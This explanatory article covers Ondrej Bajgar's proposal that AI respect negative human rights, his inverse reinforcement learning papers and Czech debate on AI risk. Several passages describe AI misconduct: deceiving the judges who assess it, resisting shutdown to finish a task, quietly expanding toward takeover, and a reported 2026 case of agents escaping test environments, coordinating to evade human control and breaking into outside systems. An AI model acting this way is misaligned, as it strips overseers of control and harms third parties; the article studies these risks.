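# Ondrej Bajgar and the Czech discussion of AI risk

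## Who is Ondrej Bajgar, and what has he said about AI risk in Czech?

Ondrej Bajgar (in Czech, Ondřej) is a machine-learning researcher whose papers list him at the University of Oxford and, most recently, also at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Most of his publications are technical, the main exception being an article he wrote with Jan Hořeňovský, a legal scholar at Charles University in Prague. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) proposed that advanced AI systems respect negative human rights, which are rights not to be interfered with, such as the right not to be killed. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2023. Both the article and his technical papers are in English. Searches in Czech and English found no Czech interview, article or talk by Bajgar, but they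 were incomplete and could have missed one.

AI safety is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the narrower task of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. A system can be misaligned without anyone misusing it, for instance because its designers specified the wrong goal. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would not meet this definition if humanity recovered.

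Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The philosopher Peter Singer called it a philosophically driven social movement for using available resources to maximize good, in a lecture abstract included in *Peter Singer in Prague* (2024), an announcement by the Centre for Philosophy, Ethics and Religion. A Czech lecture abstract from the philosophical association Jednota filozofická defines it similarly and adds that the movement's question leads directly to unsolved problems in ethics. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from AI, which is why its funders appear in the biographies of AI researchers, including Bajgar's.

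### Oxford and the people who paid for the work

The rights article lists two Oxford affiliations for Bajgar, the Department of Engineering Science and the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute, which closed in 2024, studied large-scale risks and the long-term future of humanity. In the acknowledgements, Bajgar thanks its Research Scholars Programme for letting him explore the ideas freely, and names Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar alongside it. He doesn't say when he was on the programme.

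Four funders supported him during parts of the project. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported him through Oxford's doctoral training centre in autonomous intelligent machines and systems, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, provided a stipend. The other two funders provided money meant for reducing existential risk. They were the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university researchers who work on such risks.

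### From reading comprehension to human preferences

Bajgar worked on other topics before AI safety. The publication list *Ondrej Bajgar* on the bibliographic site CSAuthors has 12 entries from 2016 to 2025, all with English titles. The earliest are about reading comprehension, in which a program answers questions about a passage of text, and one of them introduced BookTest, a dataset for that task. A 2017 paper is about filling in missing facts in knowledge bases, a 2018 paper is about how to evaluate the performance of network architectures, and two 2019 papers are about using automated planning to build dialogue systems. The next entry is the rights article of 2023.

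Bajgar's interest in AI safety goes back at least to 2019, so that gap does not show when it began. He and Hořeňovský cite his 2019 working paper, *Shared Safety Modules*, for the idea that companies could supply trained modules that recognise risks for whole classes of AI systems. The working paper is missing from the CSAuthors list, which is a poor guide to anything he wrote outside journals and conferences.

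Since 2024 his technical papers have dealt with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, a number that scores what happens, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Writing the reward is hard because people can rarely put everything they care about into a number. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and the program works out which reward would explain that person's behaviour.

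Bajgar, Gould and colleagues write in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it is essential to reliably align the decisions of increasingly autonomous systems with human preferences. They start from three principles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the AI's only objective is to realise human preferences, the AI is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

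Bajgar uses the Bayesian version of the technique, which turns that uncertainty into mathematics. The program begins with a prior p(r), a spread of belief over possible rewards r. It then updates on the demonstrations D:

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p(r)

To calculate p(D | r), the program needs a model of how people act. The model here is a person who usually, though not always, picks the better option. The probability of action a in state s is

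π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward that can be expected from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number β measures competence. At zero the person acts at random, and as β grows the person's choices approach the optimal ones. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1. With β = 1 the person takes the better one about 73% of the time, and with β = 2 about 88%. One odd choice is therefore only weak evidence about what the person wants.

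The 2025 paper is about choosing which situations a human should demonstrate. Human time is scarce, and the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave well may be rare in everyday data. The goal is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. For each state, the method sorts how much the current policy might lose against each alternative action into three classes: zero, below ε(1 − γ), and ε(1 − γ) or more. Here γ is the discount rate, the factor by which each later step counts for less. The method then requests the demonstration that should yield the most information about those classes. The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because losses of at most that size at every step add up to at most ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

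In the paper, Bajgar and colleagues show why the choice of question matters with a small grid containing a "jail" square that no one can leave. The only earlier method for requesting whole demonstrations picks places where the person's next action is hard to predict. Every action in jail is equally useless, so the person's choices there are always random, and the earlier method can keep requesting demonstrations from jail without learning anything. The new method measures how much a demonstration would reveal, which is nothing for one that starts in jail.

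Those experiments all used small grids, with the person's competence β known in advance. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) next moved to larger problems in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first tested their approximation on 100 random grids, where its 90% intervals contained the true reward in about 90% of states, as they should. For the closest earlier method that scales to larger problems, the figure was 52%, so that method was badly overconfident. They then trained the program on 20 demonstrations of the video game Pong, using raw pixels from the screen. It averaged 19.7 points, against 20.0 for a leading method that produces only a single best guess at the values of actions. This was the first Bayesian method of its kind to learn from raw pixels.

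Pong is far simpler than the systems that worry people, and these papers are best read as groundwork. The rights article concerned what no system may do while pursuing its goals, and Bajgar and Hořeňovský wrote that their constraints would need a positive goal beside them. Bajgar has since worked on the other half of the problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which is a way to find out what people want a system to do.

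The 2025 paper lists Bajgar only at Oxford. The August 2026 paper lists him at both Oxford and the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Czech Technical University but gives no job title, so it is unclear from the paper whether he has moved to Prague or holds a looser position there. According to the center, Michal Pěchouček founded it in 2001, and it employs more than 70 researchers in fields including game theory, robotics and cybersecurity.

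### The Czech record

There is no known Czech interview, article, podcast or recorded talk by Bajgar, so there is no example or policy demand to quote as his message to Czech listeners. Hořeňovský has given an interview about his and Bajgar's proposal, but he spoke for himself.

How much this silence means depends on the searches. Web searches paired "Ondřej Bajgar" and "Ondrej Bajgar" with Czech keywords, and a search of recent news used the name alone. Czech grammar limits what such searches can catch, because surnames change their endings. An article under his byline would carry the form "Ondřej Bajgar". An editor would more naturally title an interview *rozhovor s Ondřejem Bajgarem* and a lecture *přednáška Ondřeje Bajgara*, and the searches did not cover those forms. Search engines sometimes match the endings anyway, but not dependably. The result is therefore firmer for articles he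 might have written than for interviews he might have given. (Radek, Matěj and Adam Bajgar, whose names a search on the surname can bring up, are different people.)

The searches also left out his personal website, which is the obvious next place to look because a researcher would likely list talks and media appearances there. They did not cover the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, two online forums where people discuss AI risk, or the grant records of the Long-Term Future Fund. Those three sources are mainly in English, so they might fill in his biography but are less likely to contain anything he addressed to a Czech audience.

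Small public events are the hardest to rule out, because someone could have spoken at several without leaving anything that a search for their name would find. Masaryk University's *Effective Altruism* (2018) is a notice for an evening in Brno on 27 March 2018 about how to set priorities among global problems. The university's philosophy department organised it with the Spolek pro efektivní altruismus, the Czech effective altruism association. The notice lists Markéta Chvaja as the person responsible and links to Facebook for photos and videos. A separate record, Masaryk University's *Přednášky o efektivním altruismu* (2018), covers four guest lectures with discussions, whose topics included AI and existential risks. Its description doesn't name the speakers, so it doesn't show whether Bajgar was there.

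### His ties to Czech groups

Bajgar's ties to Czech institutions are professional. He shares equal first authorship of an article with Hořeňovský, a lawyer at Charles University, and has a recent affiliation in Prague. In the article, the two also thank several people with Czech names for comments, including Petr Agha, Kryštof Doležal and Klára Zikmundová. They thank them jointly and don't give anyone's role, so it is unclear who is Bajgar's contact and who is Hořeňovský's.

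The Prague affiliation does not by itself make him part of local work on AI ethics. AI Center FEE CTU's *Responsible AI in Prague* describes a community of researchers, students and enthusiasts who study the ethical side of AI. The core team is Jiří Němeček, Gustav Šír, Martin Krutský and Jakub Peleška, and originally included Lucie Stewart. Bajgar is not listed, but the group is open to new members and he could take part without being on the core team.

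His clearest tie to effective altruism is an international one, the Long-Term Future Fund grant. It shows that a funder in the movement thought his work worth funding, but it doesn't make him a member of any group. Other researchers with Czech careers have had similar support. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who once worked at the same Prague center, mentions backing from EA Grants, another effective altruism funding programme, on his personal page at ucw.cz, and lists AI alignment and existential risk among his research fields there. The evidence for Bajgar is thinner. It consists of a line thanking funders in one English article, and no document shows him as a member, organiser or speaker of a Czech effective altruism or AI safety group.

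## What dangers does he describe, and what rules would he set for AI?

Bajgar's fullest account of AI risk is the 2023 rights article, and the views in it are Hořeňovský's as much as his own.

### The danger of a narrow goal

Bajgar and Hořeňovský worry about systems that meet their goals in ways people would reject. Their simplest example is a robot that keeps a house clean by getting rid of the people who live there. Their real-world example is the recommender, the software that chooses what a website shows each user next. They cite claims that recommenders push users towards more extreme views because this makes users more predictable and so easier to keep on the site. This could happen without the programmers intending it.

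They expect such mistakes to do more harm as systems become more capable. A system that can search more possible solutions will find more that its designers never thought to forbid. The most extreme danger they describe is existential risk, for which they cite other writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They give no probability or detailed scenario of their own. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction could still accept most of the argument, because it depends on unforeseen harm in general.

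The two make their plainest case for regulation in *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), a short English piece for Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. They argue that reactive regulation may fail if harms become too large and arrive too quickly, and that people cannot foresee future harms in the detail that narrow rules require. They therefore want general principles with legal force, with more specific rules to fill in the detail.

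### Why negative rights?

The proposal separates a system's goal from its safety constraints. For the cleaning robot, the goal is a clean house, and the constraints are that it must not injure anyone or damage their property. Owners can then give their systems different goals while a regulator requires them all to meet the same constraints. Engineers can also test one set of constraints thoroughly and reuse it in similar systems.

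Bajgar and Hořeňovský would base the constraints on negative rights. Some safety researchers want advanced AI to learn human values in full, but people disagree about values, and a binding worldwide rule would have to pick some. Negative rights are narrower, and almost every country already protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, often through criminal law that is much older than the idea of human rights. People can support these protections for different religious, ethical or political reasons, a kind of agreement that the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

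They leave out positive rights because the duty to fulfil them falls naturally on the state, and it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide health care or a pension. Countries also disagree more about positive rights. The two kinds of rights overlap somewhat, since a right to health care includes a negative right not to be blocked from getting it. They would include such negative parts only where countries agree.

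Their starting list would almost certainly contain the rights to life, security of the person and property, and the right not to be tortured. It could grow to include a right to mental security, which Stuart Russell has suggested and which would cover a right not to be lied to by AI systems. Protections for animals or digital minds might follow.

The recommender fits this list badly, because nudging someone towards conspiracy videos does not kill, injure or rob them. When Bajgar and Hořeňovský put a similar case to GPT-3, an early language model, it answered that the plan violated freedom of thought. That is a recognised right, but countries disagree far more about its scope than they do about murder. Bajgar and Hořeňovský say that their mechanisms give only limited protection against hard-to-predict effects on society, such as those of recommenders. Their proposal is therefore strongest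 against harms that criminal law already covers, and weaker against the harm from recommenders, which they use to introduce the problem.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, could also object that constraints might block the best outcome. The authors reply that most acceptable ethical theories would not recommend extensive rights violations, and that the constraints would also restrain systems with worse goals. They concede that respecting rights is a low bar, since AI could meet it and still fail to deliver much of the good it might do.

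### Letting a court settle the meaning

"Security of the person" is too vague to program, so Bajgar and Hořeňovský borrow a solution from law. They define a behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge that it does. The judges would ask which rights are relevant, whether the AI's conduct interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. They would then answer yes or no, as the European Court of Human Rights does when it applies an equally abstract convention.

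This definition also covers conflicts between rights. Most rights are qualified, meaning the law allows some restrictions on them. When free speech conflicts with privacy, for example, judges weigh the two according to the circumstances. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, and no court may weigh them against anything. The authors expect AI to learn to imitate this weighing, but they do not want it to decide for itself that a public interest justifies overriding someone's rights. They think such exceptions should be written down in advance or left to a public authority with the legitimacy to make them.

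Court verdicts are a convenient training target, but they also give the AI a reason to influence the court. It could avoid adverse rulings by behaving well, or by deceiving or manipulating the judges. Bajgar and Hořeňovský call this one of the main open challenges and point out that many other approaches to AI safety face it too.

They sketch a partial remedy. The AI system makes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw decides whether the plan goes ahead. If it does, people check how accurate the prediction was. If it doesn't, a later and better-equipped version of the court judges the plan from the prediction, and the AI has had no chance to shape the world in which the court judges it. They would also give the judges AI assistants and let later courts revise earlier rulings, so an AI that successfully deceived the court today could still be penalised years later. They admit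 that none of this would stop an AI system that could also influence the future court.

### Predicting the ruling

Courts are too slow to approve every action, so the AI would have to predict their rulings and discard plans they would probably rule against. A machine-learning classifier would take a description of a plan and its context and estimate how likely the plan is to violate rights, and how badly. It could be trained on statutes, direct human feedback and case law. The European Court of Human Rights alone has produced more than 60,000 judgments.

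The defendants in those cases were mostly people, companies and governments. The proposal is meant for situations that nobody foresaw, where old rulings help least. Bajgar and Hořeňovský respond that an uncertain system should be cautious. It should prefer solutions that people have already approved, ask a human, or do nothing where that is safe. They also argue that the worst risks come from systems that are good at predicting the consequences of their actions, and that such systems should usually be able to predict the consequences for rights too. This is plausible for physical harm but less convincing where the difficulty is legal, because knowing exactly what will happen doesn't settle how a court would judge it.

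When they wrote, they had only a short experiment with GPT-3, and they said that its ability was not robust. Newer results are mixed. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and experts labelled the 4,496 answers. An AI judge reproduced the experts' labels with an F1 score of 89.8%, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms. This resembles the task in the rights article, though the judge rated written answers instead of plans. The experts' labels also might not match a court's rulings. They marked two chatbots down for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible death threats, although such threats are a crime in many countries.

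*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which models had to identify the legal issue in a realistic scenario, recall the rule, apply it and propose a remedy. Three leading models scored about 50–57%, and on the questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting violations. The pilot covers only the right to water, which is largely a claim on the state, so it gives only indirect evidence of how models handle negative rights. Still, neither result comes close to the reliability the proposal needs.

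### How much risk should the system accept?

Once the system has estimated the risk, it needs a rule for acting on that estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender can choose between three strategies. Its goal is to maximise the minutes each user spends on the site.

| Minutes of use | Predicted chance of a rights violation | Minutes minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 26 |
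| 55 | 3% | 13 |
| 70 | 40% | −490 |

Without a safety constraint, the recommender picks the 70-minute strategy. A 5% limit on the chance of a violation rules out that strategy, so the recommender picks the 55-minute one instead.

Bajgar and Hořeňovský would set a ceiling on risk and also penalise the risk that remains below it, as the last column of the table shows. They set the penalty for a violation at R_max / p, where R_max is the most the system could gain from its goal, here 70 minutes. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula doesn't enforce that probability. With p = 0.95, the penalty would be only about 74 minutes, so a 70-minute strategy with a 90% chance of violating rights would still score about 4, which is better than doing nothing.

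The formula makes sense if p is the highest tolerable chance of a violation. With p = 0.05, the penalty is 70 / 0.05 = 1,400 minutes. A strategy with a risk above 5% then has an expected penalty of more than 70 minutes, which is more than it could gain. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 minutes for the 55-minute strategy and 14 minutes for the 40-minute one, so the recommender now picks the 40-minute strategy.

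A real ceiling would have to be much lower than 5%. If the 3% in the table were the chance for each user, a site with a million users could expect 30,000 violations. The authors want an extremely low threshold, but not zero, because almost every action carries some risk and a zero threshold would stop the system from doing almost anything. They note that society tolerates about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles, and think advanced AI might do far better.

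Such small numbers are useful only if the predictions are accurate. A system that searches thousands of plans for a profitable one just under the ceiling will tend to find plans whose risk it has underestimated. The authors ask for well-calibrated estimates, ideally with formal guarantees. They suggest Bayesian methods but note doubts about whether these scale. They also want the system's objective to include rights during training. If a separate filter blocked bad plans instead, the rest of the system would have an incentive to find the closest plan that the filter missed.

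The designers must also limit the reward, because a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for any violation. Some goals, however, have no natural limit. In the paper's example, an owner wants as many happy descendants as possible and prefers a 25% chance of 1,000 to a 50% chance of 100. If the designers cap the reward by scoring 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99, the first gamble is worth about 25 and the second 45, so the system chooses the second, against its owner's wishes. Bajgar and Hořeňovský leave this problem open.

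*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, also keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as help with mass-casualty weapons. It describes these rules as filters on acceptable actions that Claude should never weigh against other aims. In other cases, Anthropic generally prefers trained judgement to rules. Anthropic wrote the limits itself, whereas Bajgar and Hořeňovský want a public convention and a court. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, object that the constitution never mentions human rights. They would extend its firm rules to serious human rights violations.

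### Who would enforce it?

The authors describe the legal part of their proposal as exploratory. Countries would agree on a convention that lists the protected rights, perhaps through the United Nations or a smaller group that others could join. National courts would handle most cases against companies. An international agency, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could monitor AI systems and settle disputes between states. Private firms would supply most of the training data and safety checks under government supervision. In the Verfassungsblog piece, the authors add that producers should be legally liable if their systems violate the convention.

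States would disagree about what the rights mean. Bajgar and Hořeňovský would leave regional courts some room to differ, and an AI system could stay safe by avoiding anything that any of these courts might condemn. This works for many actions, but it fails where rights conflict. If one country's court holds that a post violates someone's privacy, and another's holds that removing it violates free speech, one of them would condemn an AI moderator whether it left the post up or took it down.

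It may also be unclear which country's law applies. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that the answer could depend on where the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They also warn that legal concepts built around people, such as intent, may not suit AI, and cite the rights article when discussing similar difficulties with human rights. They still think law is valuable as a minimum standard for how AI should behave, which is close to Bajgar and Hořeňovský's view.

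The authors also expect political trouble. Governments could weaken the convention during negotiations or ignore it afterwards, and judges could take on too much power. In response, they cite the mostly successful efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and argue that even authoritarian governments don't want AI violating rights on its own initiative. That argument may hold for a malfunctioning robot, but it hardly applies to a system that a government deliberately uses against its own citizens.

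The proposal doesn't cover many such systems in any case, because it applies only to civilian AI. Bajgar and Hořeňovský leave out military and other security uses, which they consider more complicated, and suggest that a version based on the laws of war could come later. This is a large gap in a plan for long-term safety, since states may build some of the most dangerous systems for their armies and security services.

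### His later technical work

The rights article briefly mentions inverse reinforcement learning as one way for a system to learn constraints, by observing what people avoid while they pursue their goals. Bajgar's later papers use the technique to learn rewards. In Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the aim was to make the Bayesian version cheaper. Earlier methods guessed a reward and then had to solve a whole planning problem to find the value of each action, often thousands of times. The 2024 method guesses the values first and works back to the reward:

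R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The immediate reward is the total value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows. If an action is worth 10 in total, the best continuation is worth 8 and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

The 2025 paper, on choosing which demonstrations to request, adds a bound on how many demonstrations the method should need on average. Bajgar and colleagues also give a variant for cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself, for example to study what motivates mice in a maze. Neither paper's introduction mentions the rights proposal.

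## How were the proposal and long-term AI risk presented to the Czech public?

Hořeňovský explained the rights proposal to a wider audience in Charles University's *Artificial Intelligence is Still Largely Unchartered Territory*, an interview by Pavel Nesit, an editor in its communications department. The English version is undated but probably from 2023, since it mentions that the article came out in April. Searches found no Czech original. The Czech side of the university's publication catalogue shows the abstract by Bajgar and Horenovsky only in English, as it does for an earlier version, *Negative Human Rights as a Framework for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), in which a hypothetical street-cleaning robot locks up partying teenagers because they make a mess at night.

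Hořeňovský says in the interview that most work on law and AI is about regulating developers or deciding who is liable for damage, while he and Bajgar wanted each advanced AI system itself to respect negative rights. He prefers a few very abstract principles to the complex codes in most current proposals. He compares their reliance on one body's rulings to legal realism, roughly the view that the law is what courts actually decide.

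All of that matches the article, but Hořeňovský's main example in the interview makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. A social media algorithm could keep people online by showing them conspiracy videos and feeding their paranoia. Hořeňovský says the mechanism would exclude this strategy because it violates freedom of thought, but according to the article, it would give only limited protection against such effects.

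The interview also leaves out the proposed worldwide convention and the existential risks that helped motivate the proposal, though it does describe the design for safer AI systems. Nesit asked whether international conventions might help, given that societies hold different values, and what could be done if countries regulated AI differently. Hořeňovský answered the first question by explaining why he and Bajgar avoid the term "human values", and the second by pointing to laws that already apply to AI. He said only that researchers have identified the dangers well but are weaker on solutions that work both legally and technically. The format may partly explain the omissions, since Hořeňovský said that work across disciplines sometimes has to be simplified a lot.

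### Old laws and new rules

Hořeňovský complains that new drafts often overlap unnecessarily with existing rules, such as those on consumer protection and personal data. His example is a ban on public authorities using AI for mass surveillance. He asks whether the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, part of the Czech constitutional order, already covers this.

This seems to conflict with an article that calls for a new convention, because most of what the convention would prohibit, such as killing and theft, is already illegal. But the two positions can be reconciled. Existing law restricts what people and companies may do, but no court can prosecute a robot, and a developer who could not have foreseen a harm may not be criminally liable for it. The convention would apply the same prohibitions to the AI system's own behaviour.

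The same reasoning supports some of the drafts he criticises. A new rule can repeat an old right and still add something useful, such as a duty to test a system before anyone uses it. The Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) gives another reason in a leaflet on the EU's AI Act: a company can meet one set of requirements instead of 27 and gain access to 450 million customers. The Czech charter cannot offer companies that advantage. Bajgar and Hořeňovský also want common rules, but worldwide and for safety.

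### Where the AI Act stands

The AI Act was still a draft when Hořeňovský spoke. It sorts AI systems by risk and places duties mainly on the organisations that develop or use them. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in Czechia. Dolejš (2026) reports in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze* that it became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, with stricter rules to follow later. The European Parliament had approved a delay to parts of the act. Sedlák credits the delay largely to Czech work in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*. Radim Polčák, a law scholar and vice-rector of Masaryk University, argues in e15's *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* that the act took effect too early and needed amending before it had really applied.

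Czechia also needs a national law to settle who enforces the act. The Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO, 2026) announced on 9 November 2026 that the government had approved the bill, which must still pass parliament. ČTÚ would be the main supervisor. The bill also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out a product under ČTÚ's supervision before selling it. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) puts the cost at more than 207 million crowns by 2028, with at least 24 new full-time posts at ČTÚ, and notes that Czechia missed the EU deadline a year earlier. Sedlák reports in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz* that the office's AI department started work on 1 September, without waiting for the law.

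Under the bill, the office could first ask a company to fix a breach, and it would not open proceedings if the company did so. This is reasonable for a missing label or incomplete paperwork, but it would not help with the harms that most worry Bajgar and Hořeňovský, which might be too large and fast to correct afterwards. In the ministry's announcement, the minister, Karel Havlíček, instead presents AI as a chance for Czech industry to become more productive.

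### Could the world slow down?

Other people brought long-term AI risk to Czech audiences, and no source shows that Bajgar took part in their exchanges. One is the mathematician Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made up of people and AIs at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague. Czech media often quoted him during the covid pandemic, when he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two Oxford affiliations listed in Bajgar's rights article.

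According to undated summaries on iROZHLAS, Czech Radio's news site, Kulveit thinks people must regulate AI for things to turn out well, and he worries that the political will may come only after a major disaster. He would also welcome an agreement to slow the growth of AI models. The philosopher David Černý replies that this is unrealistic.

Kulveit's worry about timing resembles one of his pandemic arguments. He was among the experts who criticised a plan to tie covid measures to how full intensive care units were. Patients reach intensive care well after they are infected, so a government that waits for full wards acts late. In Český rozhlas Plus' *Hrozí, že kvůli AI přestanou státy potřebovat své občany* (2 October 2026), he says that in early September people were treating AI risk as Europeans had treated the first reports from Wuhan, though the mood had since changed. Bajgar and Hořeňovský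 likewise want rules before the harm occurs.

Someone could accept Černý's objection about feasibility and still think a slowdown would be good. Petr Koubský, science editor of the newspaper Deník N, took roughly that position in Český rozhlas Plus' *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026), after Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei had called for slower development. Koubský considers the security risks clear, but he suspects that Anthropic's stock market plans motivated the warning, and he doubts that American firms could agree among themselves, let alone with China. His doubt about agreement is the stronger point, because the suspicion about motives is weak evidence about the danger, which he accepts anyway.

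*AI 2040*, in the Czech newsletter budoucnostsai, describes a scenario of the same name in which China agrees to stop training more capable models in 2029 because it is behind and would gain from a pause. Most other countries join. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI reach the level of the cleverest humans, then hold it there until they can make a superintelligence that cares about people. The newsletter's author would prefer a longer pause that starts earlier. Developers cannot predict exactly how much a training run will improve a model, so a plan to stop just short of the dangerous level could easily overshoot.

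The rights proposal is easier to start because it does not require a slowdown. A few countries could require AI systems to respect rights at home while others refused, although the participating countries' companies might bear extra costs. The proposal would still need broad agreement to work against global dangers, so Černý's doubt also applies to it, though less strongly. Věra Jourová, a former vice-president of the European Commission, supports the international half of the proposal, without referring to it, in *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* (2026). She argues that some growing problems, including AI without rules or safety guarantees, need global solutions through the United Nations, though she grants that people have good reason to call the organisation toothless.

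### A booklet against fear

Černý also disputes the danger itself. He and ten others wrote *Máme se bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should we be afraid of AI?"), a 2023 booklet from the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST). It calls fears of an AI takeover exaggerated and identifies how people use and train AI as the greater risk.

The booklet describes the opposing argument fairly. In that argument, people build an AI with abilities as broad as their own and ask it to improve itself. Each version then builds a better one, until nobody can understand or control the result. Even if it isn't hostile, the system might do a task that people gave it in a way that threatens their existence, and it might stop them from switching it off because that would interrupt the task. Bajgar and Hořeňovský's house-cleaning robot is a small version of the same problem.

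The authors reply that general AI was nowhere near in 2023 and that language models do not understand anything. They support the second claim with John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a detailed manual that tells him which characters to send out in reply to those he receives. People outside think he speaks Chinese. The authors say GPT-4 is a huge Chinese room that had to write its own manual.

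This is a weak answer to the fear, even if they are right about understanding. The booklet says that a superintelligence need not have self-awareness or other human traits. A system that searches through many plans can pick a harmful one even if it doesn't understand what harm is. The booklet claims that these networks can do only what people built and trained them to do. In the October 2026 programme, Kulveit said this had long been untrue and pointed out that AI had since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

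Černý knows the other side's arguments well. His undated slides, *Existenční rizika*, cover the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with nearly any aim. They also include a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the use of atomic energy as nonsense, and the next day Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. The story is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a technology is far away, including the booklet's. Černý was harsher about the people making the arguments. In *Opravdu se máme bát umělé inteligence?*, a paper for physics teachers, he and Wiedermann accuse well-known "technopessimists" of exploiting the attention around an open letter that called for a six-month halt.

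The booklet is more convincing about the harms of its own time, such as biased decisions that nobody can explain or appeal against. According to the booklet, people are at fault. For example, a chatbot that becomes racist learned this from racist conversations that people chose as training data. Bajgar and Hořeňovský could accept this, because in their examples too, problems start when designers leave something out of the goal.

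The booklet and the rights article differ more over the remedy. The booklet mainly recommends "algorithmic literacy", meaning the knowledge and habits people need to use AI sensibly, while the article proposes limits inside the system. Near the end, the booklet also calls on developers to build respect for human rights and values into how AI systems make decisions. This is close to the rights proposal, but the booklet does not specify which rights or who would interpret them, and it includes "values", a word Hořeňovský considers too ambiguous for regulation.

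### Loss of control in 2026

By 2026 some Czech commentators were treating loss of control over AI as a serious possibility. One was Karel Sál, a political scientist who writes for the Prague think tank Institut pro politiku a společnost. His *AI jako hrozba* (2026) separates ordinary dangers, such as job losses and help for criminals, from threats to the existence of human society. He argues that an AI with its own goals would have no reason to use up resources on a war and could instead quietly expand its infrastructure and persuade people to stop having children.

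He then suggests that this may already be happening, since births are falling where digital technology is common, and admits that he is close to conspiracy thinking. The evidence is poor, because Japan's birth rate fell below replacement level in the 1970s, long before chatbots. He gives Iran and much of South America as places without the decline, but they are now below replacement level too. His more general point, that a capable system could pursue its goal covertly, does not depend on the birth rates. The AI in the rights article might similarly deceive the judges who assess it.

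*Máme se připravovat na AI apokalypsu?* (Ferčíková Konečná, 2026), published in the online daily Deník Referendum, has better evidence. It describes how AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments that summer and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had coordinated for three months to get around human control before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another agent, looking for statistics, bypassed restrictions in Australia's Medicare system and reached non-public files.

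The Medicare case fits the rights article closely, because the task was harmless and only the method was harmful. It also shows how much depends on which rights are listed, since privacy is not among those the authors thought almost certain to be included.

Ferčíková Konečná considers an attack on critical infrastructure the most likely catastrophe. She cites the December 2025 cyberattack on more than 30 Polish wind and solar plants and a large heating plant. That attack shows that infrastructure is vulnerable, but not that an AI would attack it on its own. In another of her scenarios, autonomous weapons strike nuclear facilities. The rights proposal would not prevent this because it covers only civilian AI.

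In *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole. Nikdo k nim nemá šém*, the commentator Jiří Pehe (2026) blames politics. He writes that leaders of the great powers put winning the technology race above everything else, and that politicians play down predictions that AI could destroy civilisation. His title refers to the golem, the clay giant of Prague legend, which people control with an object called a shem. In a well-known Czech film, the golem obeys whoever puts the shem in its forehead. Bajgar and Hořeňovský instead want limits that would bind the system no matter who was giving the orders.

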